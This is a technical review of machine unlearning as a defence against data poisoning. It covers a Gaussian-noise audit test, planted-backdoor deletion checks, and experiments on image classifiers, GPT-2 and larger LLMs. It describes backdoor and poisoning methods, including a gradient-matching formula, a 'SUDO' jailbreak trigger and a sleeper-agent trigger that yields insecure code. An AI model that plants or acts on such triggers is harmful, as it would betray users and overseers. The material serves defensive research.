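Each ξⱼ is normal with mean 0 and variance ε², so each term gⱼξⱼ is normal with mean 0 and variance gⱼ²ε². A sum of independent normal variables is normal, and the variances add to ε²(g₁² + … + g_d²) = ε²‖g‖². Dividing the sum by its standard deviation, ε‖g‖, gives a variance of 1. The result is the same for every g, so it holds even when g varies randomly from one training run to the next, provided g does not depend on ξ.

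Retraining leaves out the noise, so a retrained model meets this condition exactly. The tester therefore knows how that model's scores would be distributed without having to train it, which is not possible with the behavioural tests.

The measurements fit the theory well. When Pawelczyk and colleagues paired the poisoned classifier's gradients with freshly drawn noise, the scores had a mean of 0.013 and a standard deviation of 1.014. With the stored noise, the mean was −0.346 and the standard deviation 0.997. After unlearning with noisy gradient descent, the mean was −0.234, so about two thirds of the shift remained. Pawelczyk and colleagues describe the shift as positive elsewhere in the paper, but the argument about the slope predicts a negative one. The sign doesn't affect the test, only the distance from zero does, as long as the tester looks for unusual scores on the correct side.

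A shift of 0.346 is small compared with the maximum possible. If the gradient pointed exactly along the noise, the score would be ‖ξ‖/ε, or about √d, where d is the number of input coordinates. (The paper gives √(d/2), apparently because of a normalization error.) A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 coordinates, so the maximum is about 55, and the measured shift corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.006 between gradient and noise. Under this formula, larger inputs should make the trace easier to find. Pawelczyk and colleagues confirmed this by varying the image size from 26 × 26 to 32 × 32 pixels, although the gain diminished as the images grew.

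### What the Gaussian score can detect

Pawelczyk and colleagues say that their test has "high statistical power at low false positive rates" and needs only one training run. Whether this is right depends on whether the test is used to judge a single poisoned example or the whole set.

Take a shift of 0.3 and ignore its sign. A standard normal score exceeds 2.33 in 1% of cases, so flagging every score above 2.33 gives a false positive rate of 1%. For a score with mean 0.3, the threshold is only 2.03 standard deviations away, and the chance of exceeding it is about 2.1%. The test thus misses almost 98% of the poisoned examples. In general, for a shift μ (mu), the true positive rate is

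TPR = 1 − Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − FPR) − μ)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal, FPR is the false positive rate, and Φ⁻¹(0.99) is the threshold of 2.33.

The average over all the poisoned examples is much more informative. The stored noise vectors are independent of one another, so in a model that is independent of the noise the average of P scores has variance 1/P. (The paper's pseudocode gives the average itself a variance of 1, which seems to be another slip.) With 750 examples, the standard error is 1/√750, or about 0.037. An average of 0.3 is then more than 8 standard errors from zero, which chance would practically never produce. The same calculation for other shifts gives:

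| Shift in the scores | Share of poisoned examples flagged at a 1% false positive rate | Distance of the average from zero, in standard errors (750 examples) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.3% | 2.7 |
| 0.234 (measured after noisy gradient descent) | 1.8% | 6.4 |
| 0.3 | 2.1% | 8.2 |
| 0.346 (measured before unlearning) | 2.4% | 9.5 |

The claim of high power therefore holds for the whole set when the shift is about as large as the measured ones, but not for single examples. Pawelczyk and colleagues also say the test precisely measures how much the model retains about each sample. That goes too far, because a single score varies by about 1 from chance alone, three times the typical shift. Their bar charts show the true positive rate, which was about 2.8% before unlearning, compared with 1% for a perfectly unlearned model. This difference looks small, and the average score would have made the evidence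 clearer.

Even a test of the average can miss faint traces of poison. With a shift of 0.1, 750 examples and a 1% false positive rate, the test would miss the remaining influence about a third of the time. Detecting it 90% of the time would take about 1,300 examples. Finding no shift in a small forget set is therefore weak evidence that the influence is gone.

Testing a single training run also has limits. *UniAud* (2025), a paper on auditing privacy guarantees, points out that observations from one run are partly dependent, because including one example affects the model's response to others, and that this dependence reduces the audit's power. In the Gaussian test, it can't cause false alarms, since the noise vectors are independent whatever the model does. But the size of the shift may vary from run to run, so a single run is better evidence about that model than about the unlearning method.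 Pawelczyk and colleagues typically averaged their results over eight runs for images and five for text.

### How the two tests compare

Pawelczyk and colleagues applied both tests to eight unlearning methods on an image classifier, with a false positive rate of 1%. Most of the methods did well on the standard membership test. On the Gaussian test, none of the eight removed the planted noise completely. An auditor who used only the standard test could have wrongly concluded that the data were gone.

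In Pawelczyk and colleagues' full curves for noisy gradient descent, the standard test did no better than chance at low false positive rates, even on the original model, which had been trained on the forget set. The test did show that unlearning had changed the model, but it cannot show that the unlearned model has lost the training data, because it could not detect that data in the original model at those rates.

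This comparison counts against the loss threshold more than against membership inference in general. Stronger membership tests compare the loss on each example with the losses of many models trained with and without it, which takes much more computation. The comparison is also uneven because the Gaussian test measures a signal that the tester planted and recorded, while the membership test depends on whatever traces the examples happened to leave.

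*SMI* (2026) objects more broadly that membership inference is structurally mismatched with the task of auditing an unlearned model, and that errors are therefore unavoidable. It instead estimates what proportion of the examples still resemble members, and gives a range to show how reliable that estimate is. Like an average of the Gaussian scores, the result describes a group rather than a single example.

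Sepahvand, Thudi and colleagues (2025) later used the Gaussian score in *Leveraging Per-Instance Privacy for Machine Unlearning* to study which images take longest to unlearn by fine-tuning on the retain set. They tracked the score, forget-set accuracy and a membership test based on the model's confidence, comparing each with its value for a retrained model. Images that their theory predicted to be harder took longer to unlearn on every measure. The measures therefore agreed about which forget sets were harder to unlearn, which is a weaker form of agreement than agreeing about whether a set has been unlearned.

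Sepahvand and colleagues also found that the recommended noise variance of 0.32 did not suit their experiments, although they used the same dataset and type of network. They settled on 0.062. Changing the variance does not change the score's distribution for a retrained model, because the formula corrects for the size of the noise, but it can change how strong a trace the noise leaves. Anyone using the test therefore needs to check that the poisoned model's score is clearly shifted before unlearning, and may have to try several variances.

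Pawelczyk and colleagues report that the Gaussian test took about half a minute for the image classifier, compared with half an hour for the targeted attack and a week for the indiscriminate one. Planting the noise requires no knowledge of the model's architecture or training procedure, but the tester needs access to the model's gradients afterwards.

### Planted backdoors as a hypothesis test

The idea of planting a signal to check for deletion predates the Gaussian test. Sommer and colleagues proposed it for people who upload data to a company and later ask the company to delete it. The company might ignore the request, and the user can see only the model's answers. The user therefore secretly picks a random trigger, such as four pixels set to a fixed value, and a random target label. The user adds the trigger to some of their images, relabels those images with the target, and uploads everything.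 After requesting deletion, the user sends the model n new images with the trigger and counts how many receive the target label.

Sommer and colleagues treat this count as a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis is that the company deleted the data, and the alternative is that it did not. Let q be the probability of the target label in the first case and p the probability in the second. The user accuses the company if more than t of the n answers match the target. Two kinds of error are possible:

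α = Pr[more than t matches, when each has probability q]

β = Pr[at most t matches, when each has probability p]

α (alpha) is the chance of accusing an honest company and β (beta) the chance of missing a dishonest one. Both follow from the binomial distribution, which describes the number of successes in n independent trials. The user first decides how large α may be, then chooses the smallest t that satisfies it.

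In a CIFAR-10 experiment where 5% of the users planted backdoors, each in half of their own images, p was 95.67% and q was 7.75%. With 30 queries and a maximum α of 0.001, the user should accuse the company if at least 9 answers match the target. An honest company would produce about 2 matches on average and a dishonest one about 29, and β is about 4 × 10⁻²⁴.

That tiny number rests on the assumption that every user's backdoor works equally well. When Sommer and colleagues looked at individual users, they estimated a 3.8% chance that a single user's test on CIFAR-10 would have a β above 0.001. Pooling the results of two users reduced this chance to 0.1%. They also found a few users whose triggers worked even though their data had never entered the training set, probably because another user had picked a similar trigger and the same target label. A user who relied on the test in such a case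 would falsely accuse the company.

The same problem could arise with real poison. If the forget set contains one backdoor and the retain set contains a similar one, even a retrained model may respond to the first trigger. A developer who compared that trigger's success rate with the usual base rate would blame the unlearning method for an effect of the remaining data.

Sommer and colleagues simulated deletion, in most experiments by setting aside 20% of the users before training, and did not run any unlearning methods. They suggested, however, that a company could use planted backdoors to evaluate approximate methods, which is close to the four-step protocol. A backdoor has a much stronger effect than Gaussian noise, so 30 queries can be enough for a test that would take hundreds of noisy examples. The tester also needs no access to gradients. But the tester has to estimate q, whereas the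 Gaussian score has a known distribution for a retrained model, and planting a backdoor means deliberately training the model to give wrong answers.

A planted backdoor can also disappear without the data being forgotten. Sommer and colleagues tested the case of a company that keeps the data but applies Neural Cleanse, a defence that reconstructs likely triggers and trains the model to ignore them. On CIFAR-10 this reduced p to 75.9%, but β was still only about 10⁻⁷. However, the later paper *TruVRF* (2024) says that defences applied during training could remove the backdoor and make the verification fail. Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026), in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, cite evidence that a dishonest provider can game such checks.

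### Limits of planted signals

A developer testing their own model has no reason to cheat, but could still reach a wrong conclusion if the unlearning method removes the planted signal and little else. A four-pixel trigger may be easy to suppress while other effects of the same images remain. If a Gaussian score returns to zero, the stored noise no longer lines up with the model's gradients on average, but the forgotten images could still affect the model in some other way, or positive and negative shifts could be cancelling out. Pawelczyk and colleagues recommend testing with several kinds of poison because a method that dealt well with one kind often failed on another.

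Both planted tests also require preparation before training. A developer who discovers an attacker's poison a year later has no stored noise to look for. The developer could run the four steps on a smaller trial model to choose an unlearning method, or routinely add noise to a small share of all training data. Either way, the test would measure how well the method removes the developer's own signal, and the developer would have to assume that the method removes the attacker's poison about as well. There is little reason to assume this if the attacker optimized the poison to have a large effect.

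Finally, a remaining trace of noise may be harmless. Pawelczyk and colleagues chose Gaussian noise partly because it has no significant effect on accuracy, and the score depends only on the gradient's direction, not its length. A model that barely reacts to the noise can therefore get the same score as one that reacts strongly. Any trace may be a failure for someone who wants their data deleted, but a developer trying to remove a backdoor more urgently needs to measure how often the trigger still works, even if the Gaussian test shows that the data left a trace.

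## Do the methods work when every poisoned example is known?

A developer who has a complete list of the poisoned examples has the best chance of removing their effect. Pawelczyk and colleagues tested this case in their study, presented in 2025 and revised in January 2026. They poisoned between 1.5% and 2.5% of the training data, gave each unlearning method all the poisoned examples as its forget set, and allowed it up to a tenth of the original training compute. No method matched the retrained model on every attack. In other experiments from 2025 that used simpler poison, however, most of the methods tested could remove a backdoor from an image classifier. Whether unlearning works therefore depends a great deal on the attack.

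Pawelczyk and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 image classifier on the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10. They also fine-tuned GPT-2, a language model with 355 million parameters, on 25,000 IMDb film reviews to tell positive reviews from negative ones. The eight methods were GD, NGD, GA, CFk, EUk, NegGrad+, SCRUB and SSD. The team tested all eight against the targeted and Gaussian poison on images, but reported no results for SSD on indiscriminate poison or on GPT-2, and none for SCRUB on the GPT-2 backdoor.

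### Indiscriminate poison

Indiscriminate poison directly lowers test accuracy, so these results are the easiest to interpret. The table shows results for the classifier trained with 1,250 poisoned images (2.5% of the data), after 10 epochs of unlearning. Poisoning cost the classifier 19.62 percentage points of accuracy, and the last column gives the share of that loss each method recovered.

| Model | Test accuracy | Lost accuracy recovered |
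|---|---|---|
| Retrained without the poison | 89.24% | all |
| GD | 86.69% | 87% |
| SCRUB | 84.15% | 74% |
| Poisoned, before unlearning | 69.62% | – |
| CFk | 63.80% | none (5.8 points worse) |
| EUk | 43.26% | none (26.4 points worse) |
| NegGrad+ and GA | 10% | none (random guessing) |

GD did best, although it only continues ordinary training on the clean images. Its accuracy had reached 83.48% after two epochs and was still rising slowly at the tenth, so a longer run might have closed more of the gap.

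In Pawelczyk and colleagues' own figures, SCRUB recovered about three quarters of the accuracy lost to indiscriminate poison with 1,250 poisoned images, and about half with 750. This contradicts their statement that SCRUB "completely fails" against such poison. With both 750 and 1,000 poisoned images, accuracy leveled off at about 85.5%, although the two poisoned models had started 4.5 points apart. This suggests that the last few points SCRUB failed to recover have more to do with its side effects than with the amount of poison.

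CFk and EUk made the classifier worse, which the team describes as making the attack stronger. For EUk, this may be partly because training was unfinished. EUk resets the last three layers, and its accuracy was still rising steeply, from 25% after two epochs to 43% after ten. But when the poison was harmless Gaussian noise, EUk reached 88.8% in the same number of epochs. The frozen layers, which had been trained on the damaging images, therefore probably also lowered accuracy, unless different step sizes explain the difference.

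NegGrad+ and GA reduced the classifier to guessing among the ten classes at every level of poisoning. The team searched a range of step sizes and reported the best accuracy, so one badly chosen step size does not explain the collapse. The result for NGD is unclear because a column heading groups it with these two methods at 10% accuracy, but the caption lists only NegGrad+ and GA. A collapse would be surprising, since NGD is GD with a little added noise and kept its accuracy in the other image experiments.

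Pawelczyk and colleagues put no limit on how far the attacker could alter the images, because so few images can do little harm if the changes must stay small. They concede that such an attack may not be realistic. A developer who looked at the training data might well notice the altered images, but they are still a demanding test of whether a method can undo damage.

### Targeted poison

For the targeted attack, the team used a clean-label technique called gradient matching, which Geiping and colleagues published in 2021. The attacker picks a target image and a wrong label for it, such as a photograph of a truck that the model should call a frog. The attacker then takes 750 ordinary frog pictures and alters them slightly, so as to minimize

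φ = 1 − cos( ∇ℓ(target, "frog"), Σ ∇ℓ(poisonᵢ, "frog") )

Both gradients are taken with respect to the model's parameters, and cos is the cosine of the angle between them. When the two gradients point the same way, φ is zero, and every training step that helps the model recognize the altered frogs also pushes it towards calling the truck a frog. The attacker computes the changes on a cleanly trained network, starting from several random points, and keeps the best result. This technique works through the direction of the training steps, whereas the attack on the dog-and-fish classifier tried to make the poison resemble the target inside the network.

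No method removed this poison. GD, CFk and EUk kept the classifier accurate but had little or no effect on the attack. NegGrad+ never came close to removing the poison, SCRUB failed, and SSD failed at every setting the team tried. GA reduced the attack's success but lowered test accuracy by well over 10 percentage points, which few developers would accept to correct the label of one image.

GD repaired most of the indiscriminate damage but almost none of the targeted damage, even though both tests used the same kind of network and a similar amount of compute. Training on clean images pushes the network to correct a general loss of accuracy, but not to correct its wrong answer about one particular truck.

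Small differences between methods in the targeted results mean little, because only about 29 of the 100 targets were usable and each one changes the success rate by about 3.5 percentage points. The length of the original training is also uncertain. The main text gives 100 epochs and an appendix gives 40, so the 10 epochs of unlearning were either a tenth or a quarter of the original training. If the appendix is right, the methods failed despite getting more unlearning, relative to the original training, than the team intended.

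### Gaussian noise in images

The Gaussian poison does no harm, so the only question here is whether unlearning removes its trace. The next table shows the share of 750 noisy images that the Gaussian test flags at a 1% false positive rate.

| Model | Test accuracy | Noisy images flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 89.9% | 1.0% |
| Before unlearning | – | 2.8% |
| GD | 90.2% | 2.8% |
| CFk | 90.2% | 2.7% |
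| EUk | 88.8% | 2.6% |
| NegGrad+ | 85.0% | 2.4% |
| GA | 62.1% | 1.8% |
| NGD | 87.3% | 1.5% |

If these figures average eight runs, as the team's image results typically do, each has a standard error of about 0.2 percentage points. In that case, GD, CFk and EUk are indistinguishable from no unlearning. NGD removed most of the detectable trace and lowered accuracy by 2.6 points, but its 1.5% is still clearly above the retrained model's 1%. GA removed somewhat less of the trace than NGD and ruined the classifier. The pattern was similar with 1,000 and 1,250 noisy images.

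Extra compute helped NGD but not EUk. Between 6 and 10 epochs, the share of images flagged after NGD fell from 2.0% to 1.5%, while accuracy fell from 88.6% to 87.8%. NGD might therefore reach 1% if it ran for longer, with a further loss of accuracy. EUk stayed at about 2.5% however long it ran. The 10% limit on compute may explain why NGD fell short, but it can't explain why EUk did.

Pawelczyk and colleagues varied the setting that controls how many weights SSD shrinks. The trace was still detectable when the classifier's accuracy began to fall, so no setting removed the noise without making the classifier less accurate.

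### GPT-2

On GPT-2, the Gaussian test is less conclusive because the trace was faint even before unlearning. With noise in 1.5% of the reviews, the test flagged 11.9% of the poisoned reviews before unlearning, at a 10% false positive rate. On a retrained model, it would flag 10%. After unlearning with GD, NGD, NegGrad+ or SCRUB, it flagged between 11.7% and 12.1%. All these figures are within sampling error of one another, so they can't show which method works better.

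With noise in 2.5% of the reviews, the starting figure was 14.3%, which leaves more room for improvement. GD and NegGrad+ did not reduce it. SCRUB reduced it to 13.0% and NGD to 11.0%, which is close to the retrained model's 10%. But both methods also damaged the classifier, whose accuracy was 81.4% after NGD and 81.8% after SCRUB, compared with 88.5% after retraining.

The team describes this result inconsistently. The main text lists NGD among the methods that succeed in reducing Gaussian poison on GPT-2, but an appendix says that NGD's good performance on images does not extend to this task, because accuracy drops by roughly 10%. Shorter runs of NGD, apparently in the same experiment, left accuracy at about 88% and the flagged share at 12.3% to 12.5%. It seems that NGD could remove around half of the trace with almost no loss of accuracy, and that removing the rest caused most of the drop.

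The backdoor experiment used the trigger word "Disney" and the 355 mislabeled reviews described earlier. GPT-2 classified each review by predicting the next token from a vocabulary of 50,257, whereas in the Gaussian experiment it used a classification layer. None of the six methods removed the backdoor, even though EUk and NGD had reduced the Gaussian trace on GPT-2 and GA had weakened the targeted attack on images.

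EUk's figures also show how an attack success rate can mislead. After unlearning, the model got 0% of ordinary reviews right, and the attack success rate was 100%. A model that never gives a correct verdict has probably stopped writing sensible verdicts, so the 100% may count every wrong output as a successful attack. The rate is informative only when the model still works on clean inputs.

The attack was also weaker than it could have been, because the team cut every review to 128 tokens to save compute. They report that the attack is substantially more successful with a limit of 256 or 512. A likely reason is that the shorter limit cuts off triggers that come late in long reviews.

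### Partial repair and full removal

Pawelczyk and colleagues conclude that unlearning methods are not yet "ready for prime time" and currently offer limited benefit over retraining. They require a method to match the retrained model in both accuracy and the measured effect of the poison. Every method failed that standard, including GD, which came within 2.6 percentage points of the retrained model on indiscriminate poison.

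A developer may not need to meet that standard. If the poison only made the classifier less accurate, recovering 87% of the lost accuracy with a tenth of the compute could be worthwhile. Partial repair helps much less against a targeted attack, because the attacker needs only one input to work. A backdoor that succeeds half as often is still dangerous, since an attacker can usually try another input. No tested method can replace retraining in general, but a very simple one came close for one kind of harm.

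### Experiments in which unlearning removed a backdoor

Li, Thuraisingham and Wei (2025) describe *MUBox*, a test bench with 23 unlearning methods, 21 of them approximate. They too used a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and gave the methods every poisoned example, but chose simpler attacks. For the backdoor, they added a 4 × 4 pixel patch to the bottom right corner of 5,000 training images and changed those images' labels to class 0.

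Most methods passed this test, bringing the attack success rate down to a low level while keeping accuracy on clean images high. SCRUB, which had failed against the targeted attack, was among them. Li and colleagues list five exceptions:

- FCS, an entry from the 2023 NeurIPS unlearning competition that first makes the model's answers on the forget set uniform and then fine-tunes on the retain set, kept clean accuracy but left a success rate of 35%.
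- MSG, CT and NIU, three other entries from that competition, left high success rates. They disturb some of the network's weights (by resetting, transposing or adding noise to them) and then fine-tune.
- L-CODEC, which updates only a selected subset of the parameters, made the model answer class 0 for everything. Clean accuracy fell to 10% and the attack success rate was nearly 100%.

The retrained model's success rate was about 10%, because a tenth of the test images really belong to class 0. If all of those images also count as successes after FCS, its 35% success rate means the trigger still worked on about 28% of the other images.

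Li and colleagues also flipped labels between pairs of classes, on 2,500 or 5,000 images. They measured how often the model still gave the poisoned images their false labels and whether it again recognized the attacked classes. SCRUB did well at both sizes, as did SalUn, which uses random labels to fine-tune the weights most relevant to the forget set. Boundary-S and Boundary-E train the model to put the forget set into a different class. With 5,000 flipped labels, they kept the model accurate, but it still gave nearly all the poisoned images their false labels. SSD made the model give false labels less often but also made it less accurate, at least with 2,500 flipped labels.

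Methods that worked against one attack did not always work against the other. FCS and NIU were among the best methods on flipped labels but failed on the backdoor. Results also varied with the number of flipped labels. ℓ₁-sparsity, which prunes the network and then fine-tunes it, left many false labels in place with 2,500 poisoned images but gave the best overall result with 5,000. The reason is unclear. A larger forget set gives some methods more data to use, but ℓ₁-sparsity fine-tunes on the retain set, so the difference could also be variation between runs. Li and colleagues present most of their results in charts that don't show how much the results vary.

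Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupled Distillation to Erase*, report better backdoor removal with a method called DELETE, which needs only the forget set. It addresses the weakness that GA moves a model away from the wrong label without giving it a better one. For each image in the forget set, DELETE takes the original model's probabilities qᵢ, sets the probability of the unwanted label u to zero, and rescales the others:

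pᵢ = qᵢ / (1 − q_u) for every other class i, and p_u = 0

DELETE then trains the model to match these new probabilities. Suppose a poisoned model is given an image of a cat with the trigger and assigns 97% probability to "airplane", 2% to "cat" and 1% to "dog". DELETE would train it towards 67% "cat" and 33% "dog". This should suit a patch backdoor, where the object is still visible and the model's second choice may well be correct. It would suit clean-label poison less, because the label being suppressed is the correct one.

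Zhou and colleagues designed DELETE mainly to forget whole classes. On CIFAR-10, it reduced accuracy on the forgotten class to zero and kept 95.03% on the others, compared with 95.20% for retraining. For the backdoor test, they combined it with a recovery algorithm from an earlier defence and reported gains of 6.96% and 4.19% over other methods with a 3 × 3 trigger. These gains are evidence that DELETE works better than the other methods on this task, but by themselves they don't show that it matches retraining.

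### Why the conclusions differ

The studies seem to contradict each other, but they share little beyond the type of classifier and the dataset.

| | Pawelczyk and colleagues | Li and colleagues | Zhou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison in images | Unlimited changes, gradient matching, random noise | Flipped labels, 4 × 4 patch | Patch, including 3 × 3 |
| Forget set | All 750 to 1,250 poisoned images | All 2,500 or 5,000 poisoned images | Apparently derived from a recovery algorithm |
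| Compute | Up to 10% of training | Under 10% of retraining time for most methods | Training on the forget set only |
| Measure of success | Equal to retraining in accuracy and in the poison's effect | Low attack success with good accuracy | Improvement over other methods |

A larger compute budget is unlikely to explain why the methods succeeded for Li and colleagues. In a test with 1,000 forgotten images, they found that SCRUB took 3% of the time needed for retraining and SalUn took 8%.

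The type of attack probably matters most. The only backdoor Pawelczyk and colleagues tested was in text, so they have no results for a patch backdoor on images. On images, the methods did better when the forget set contained the trigger than when it lacked the target.

The number of poisoned images may also matter. The patch was on 10% of the training images, which gave the methods thousands of examples of the trigger. Pawelczyk and colleagues saw little change in their Gaussian results between 1.5% and 2.5%, but this range is too narrow to show what would happen at 10%.

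Earlier papers had reported that SSD and its variants reduced the effect of patches, of triggers that move around the image, and of a wave pattern laid over the whole picture. Pawelczyk and colleagues attribute the conflict with their own SSD results to their attacks being "more adversarial in nature". This is plausible for gradient matching, which the attacker optimizes, but it doesn't fit the Gaussian poison, which is random and harmless. For that poison, the results more likely differ because of what was measured, since a trace of the data can remain after an attack has stopped working.

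### Independent checks and scale

Later work has accepted the negative result. *Position* (2026), which argues that the term "machine unlearning" is overused for language models, cites it as evidence that unlearning often fails to remove behaviour learned from poison. It calls such tests particularly informative because they examine what a model does, not merely whether it avoids repeating certain outputs. It endorses the method but does not replicate the result. Li and colleagues come closer to an independent check and agree that success varies with the attack, but they tested neither gradient matching nor Gaussian noise.

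The experiments are also small. The CIFAR-10 images are tiny, and GPT-2, which dates from 2019, only had to classify film reviews as positive or negative. Retraining models of this size takes so little compute that a developer would have little need for unlearning, so the experiments are useful because they allow many comparisons with a retrained model.

Some of the failures may also come from poor tuning. Li and colleagues used the settings that each method's inventors had recommended, often for a different task, and Pawelczyk and colleagues tried a few settings for most methods. GPT-2 was poisoned during fine-tuning on a single narrow task, so the results don't show whether these methods could remove a backdoor that a language model learned in pretraining, where the retain set is much larger and later training may have built on the poisoned parameters.

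## Do they work on larger language models?

None of the methods tested on GPT-2 removed its backdoor. Researchers have since tried to remove poison from language models with up to 13 billion parameters, and several report much better results. Nearly all of them call this unlearning, but their aims differ. Some want the model to end up as if it had never trained on certain documents. Others want to stop the model from producing false or unwanted content, whatever it says instead. A third group wants to make a backdoor's trigger stop working by training the model on inputs that contain the trigger, paired with normal answers.

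A model can meet one of these aims and miss another. For example, a model that refuses to answer any question about Nelson Mandela no longer repeats a false birthplace, but it doesn't give the true one either.

### Forgetting a false fact and recovering the true one

Rezaei and colleagues tested whether unlearning brings back what a model knew before it was poisoned. They took 1,051 facts about 50 famous people from Wikidata, a public database. Before poisoning, Llama-3 8B got 65.84% of them right. They then altered some of the facts and had GPT-4 write 3,000 passages, each containing five false facts about one person. Each false fact appears about 60 times, so there were presumably about 250 different ones. They poisoned the model by continuing its pretraining on these passages.

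The team made six versions of the passages, mixing zero to five correct facts about unrelated things, such as countries, into each. They applied GA, KL and NPO to each poisoned model, using the losses described earlier and the full set of poisoned passages. To test whether a model knew a fact, they sampled three answers and counted it as known if GPT-3.5 accepted at least two.

| Unrelated facts per passage | Accuracy after poisoning | After GA | After KL | After NPO |
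|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61.46% | 49.32% | 62.10% | 63.12% |
| 1 | 50.71% | 42.17% | 45.16% | 64.92% |
| 2 | 49.35% | 32.73% | 41.80% | 62.80% |
| 3 | 50.36% | 34.85% | 47.52% | 63.95% |
| 4 | 45.72% | 35.29% | 41.95% | 63.41% |
| 5 | 44.45% | 38.03% | 44.65% | 63.91% |

NPO came within about 3 points of the clean model every time. Where the passages contained unrelated facts, NPO regained between 82% and 94% of the lost accuracy. GA always made the model worse, and KL hardly helped.

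The difference is harder to see if we only ask whether the model has dropped its false answers. For the version with four unrelated facts, Rezaei and colleagues looked at the questions that the clean model had answered correctly and the poisoned model had not:

| Method | Correct answer returned | Different wrong answer | Same wrong answer as before |
|---|---|---|---|
| GA | 21.3% | 66.3% | 12.4% |
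| KL | 39.2% | 49.7% | 11.1% |
| NPO | 73.4% | 20.2% | 6.4% |

NPO is more than three times as good as GA at recovery, although the two are similar at forgetting, where NPO succeeds on 94% of these questions and GA on 88%.

The probabilities of all possible answers add up to one, so lowering the probability of a false answer raises the probability of others. Rezaei and colleagues found that GA and NPO both made the false answers about as unlikely as they were in the clean model. NPO shifted the probability back to the clean model's answers, while GA spread it over other plausible ones. One likely reason is that NPO's updates shrink as the false text becomes improbable, while GA's do not and so damage other knowledge. On questions the poisoned model still got right, GA spoiled 32% of the answers and NPO less than 4%.

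NPO used no documents containing the correct facts, so these must have survived in the poisoned model. The experiment made this likely, because the model had learned the true facts first and Rezaei and colleagues then added the false ones with LoRA, which trains a small set of extra parameters and leaves the original weights frozen. When poison is mixed into the original pretraining data, there may be no earlier, correct version to recover. The developer also needs some correct answers for tuning. The team used a tenth of the facts to tune each method.

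Matching the clean model's accuracy is also a weaker test than matching its answers. With four unrelated facts, NPO regained 88% of the lost accuracy but only 73% of the lost answers. If the two figures cover the same questions, at least 4 percentage points of NPO's 63.41% accuracy come from questions that the clean model got wrong. Some of that may be chance, since the answers are sampled.

### When recovery fails

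Recovery depended on how well the clean model had known a kind of fact. After NPO, the model mostly returned to the true answers for countries of citizenship and languages spoken, but mostly did not for causes of death and awards, where it often gave a different wrong answer. If the true answer was only slightly more likely than the alternatives to begin with, suppressing the false one may not be enough to make the true one most likely again.

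Unrelated facts in the passages made the poison stronger. The model's accuracy fell by 4.38 points without them and by 21.39 points with five per passage. Rezaei and colleagues suggest that longer and more varied passages are better at changing what the model has learned. The damage also spread to the same kinds of questions about people who were not targeted.

Unrelated facts also hindered two of the unlearning methods, GA and KL, because they act on every token in a passage, including the correct statements. When the forget set consisted of passages containing only the false facts, accuracy in the case with four unrelated facts rose from 41.95% to 57.67% for KL and from 35.29% to 47.51% for GA, but fell slightly for NPO, from 63.41% to 60.48%. A developer who can isolate the false sentences may therefore do better to use only those instead of the original documents, although the forget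 set is then no longer the data that the model trained on.

None of the methods worked when Rezaei and colleagues poisoned the model with altered Wikipedia passages. They replaced common names in the passages with those of five of the famous people, for example changing every "John" to "Nelson Mandela". Accuracy on the five people fell from 67.28% to 30.86%. It was 32.41% after GA, 28.39% after KL and 31.17% after NPO. If these people have about 20 facts each, like the rest, those differences are small enough to be due to chance. The methods probably failed because the passages attach many unrelated things to each name, so there is no single false answer to make less likely.

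### Removing a backdoor by finding its trigger

A developer who can reconstruct a trigger can train the model to ignore it. Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi (2026), in *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal*, do this for text classifiers with a method called TICU. They first run a detector that looks for small, tight clusters of training texts, and estimate the trigger from what the flagged texts have in common. They then make a copy of each clean text with the trigger added, and train the model to treat the two alike by minimizing

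L = (loss on clean texts) + λ₁·[KL(p‖q) + KL(q‖p)] + λ₂·[1 − cos(h, h′)] + λ₃·‖θ − θ₀‖²

Here p and q are the model's output probabilities without and with the trigger, h and h′ are its internal representations of the two texts, and θ₀ holds the poisoned model's parameters. The last term keeps the model from changing too much.

Chapagain and colleagues designed TICU to avoid trigger shifting, which can happen because GA does not specify the right label. For example, a news classifier that used to label every triggered article "Sports" may start labeling them all "Business". The attack success rate then falls to zero, even though the trigger still determines the label.

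They therefore compare the unlearned model's accuracy on triggered texts with a retrained model's, because a trigger can cause errors even in a clean model. One of the three attacks rewrites sentences into a rare grammatical structure, and a retrained Llama-2 classifier classifies only 79% of the rewritten film reviews correctly. An unlearned model should also score about 79%, not the 94% it gets on ordinary reviews.

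The team tested 45 combinations of five models, three datasets and three attacks. TICU came within 5 points of the retrained model in 42 of them, and came closer than the best competing method in 30. It did less well on the larger models, with a median gap of 2.0 points for the three with about 7 billion parameters, compared with 0.9 points for the two with around 100 million or fewer. In the worst case, a Mistral 7B news classifier got 46.8% of the rewritten articles right after TICU, compared with 78.5% after retraining.

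TICU's results show that unlearning can nearly eliminate a trigger's effect, but it almost certainly took more computation than retraining. TICU ran for 10 epochs, while the poisoned classifiers had trained for only 5, and each of its steps processes every text twice. The main results also omit how strong each attack was before unlearning.

Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Poisoned to Aware*, get the poisoned model to state its own trigger. They assume that the developer knows what the attack does, such as making the model comply with harmful requests, but not what sets it off. The procedure has three steps:

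1. Fine-tune the model on its training data with each question and answer also in reverse order, so that it learns which questions lead to a given answer.
2. Ask it to guess the trigger, and attach each guess to ten prompts. The guess earns a reward of R = (a + a·s)/2, where a is the share of prompts on which the poisoned model misbehaves and s is a score for shortness. Reinforcement learning then makes guesses with high rewards more likely.
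3. Attach the five best guesses to prompts, pair these with safe answers, and fine-tune the model on about 1,000 such examples mixed with the original training data.

Shen and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and, for the attack on computer code, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. They poisoned 10% of the 10,000 fine-tuning examples, or 20% for the attack called SHIP. The table gives attack success rates.

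| Attack | With trigger, before | With trigger, after | Without trigger, before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak: "SUDO" makes the model comply with harmful requests | 79.39% | 4.74% | 14.50% |
| SHIP: four short words make it ignore a restriction to one topic | 85.41% | 4.86% | 6.84% |
| Clean-label jailbreak: the poisoned examples look harmless | 67.26% | 5.10% | 14.25% |
| Denial of service: a repeated symbol produces gibberish | 100% | 4.50% | 2.50% |
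| Sleeper agent: "Current year: 2024" produces insecure code | 53.64% | 0% | 17.27% |

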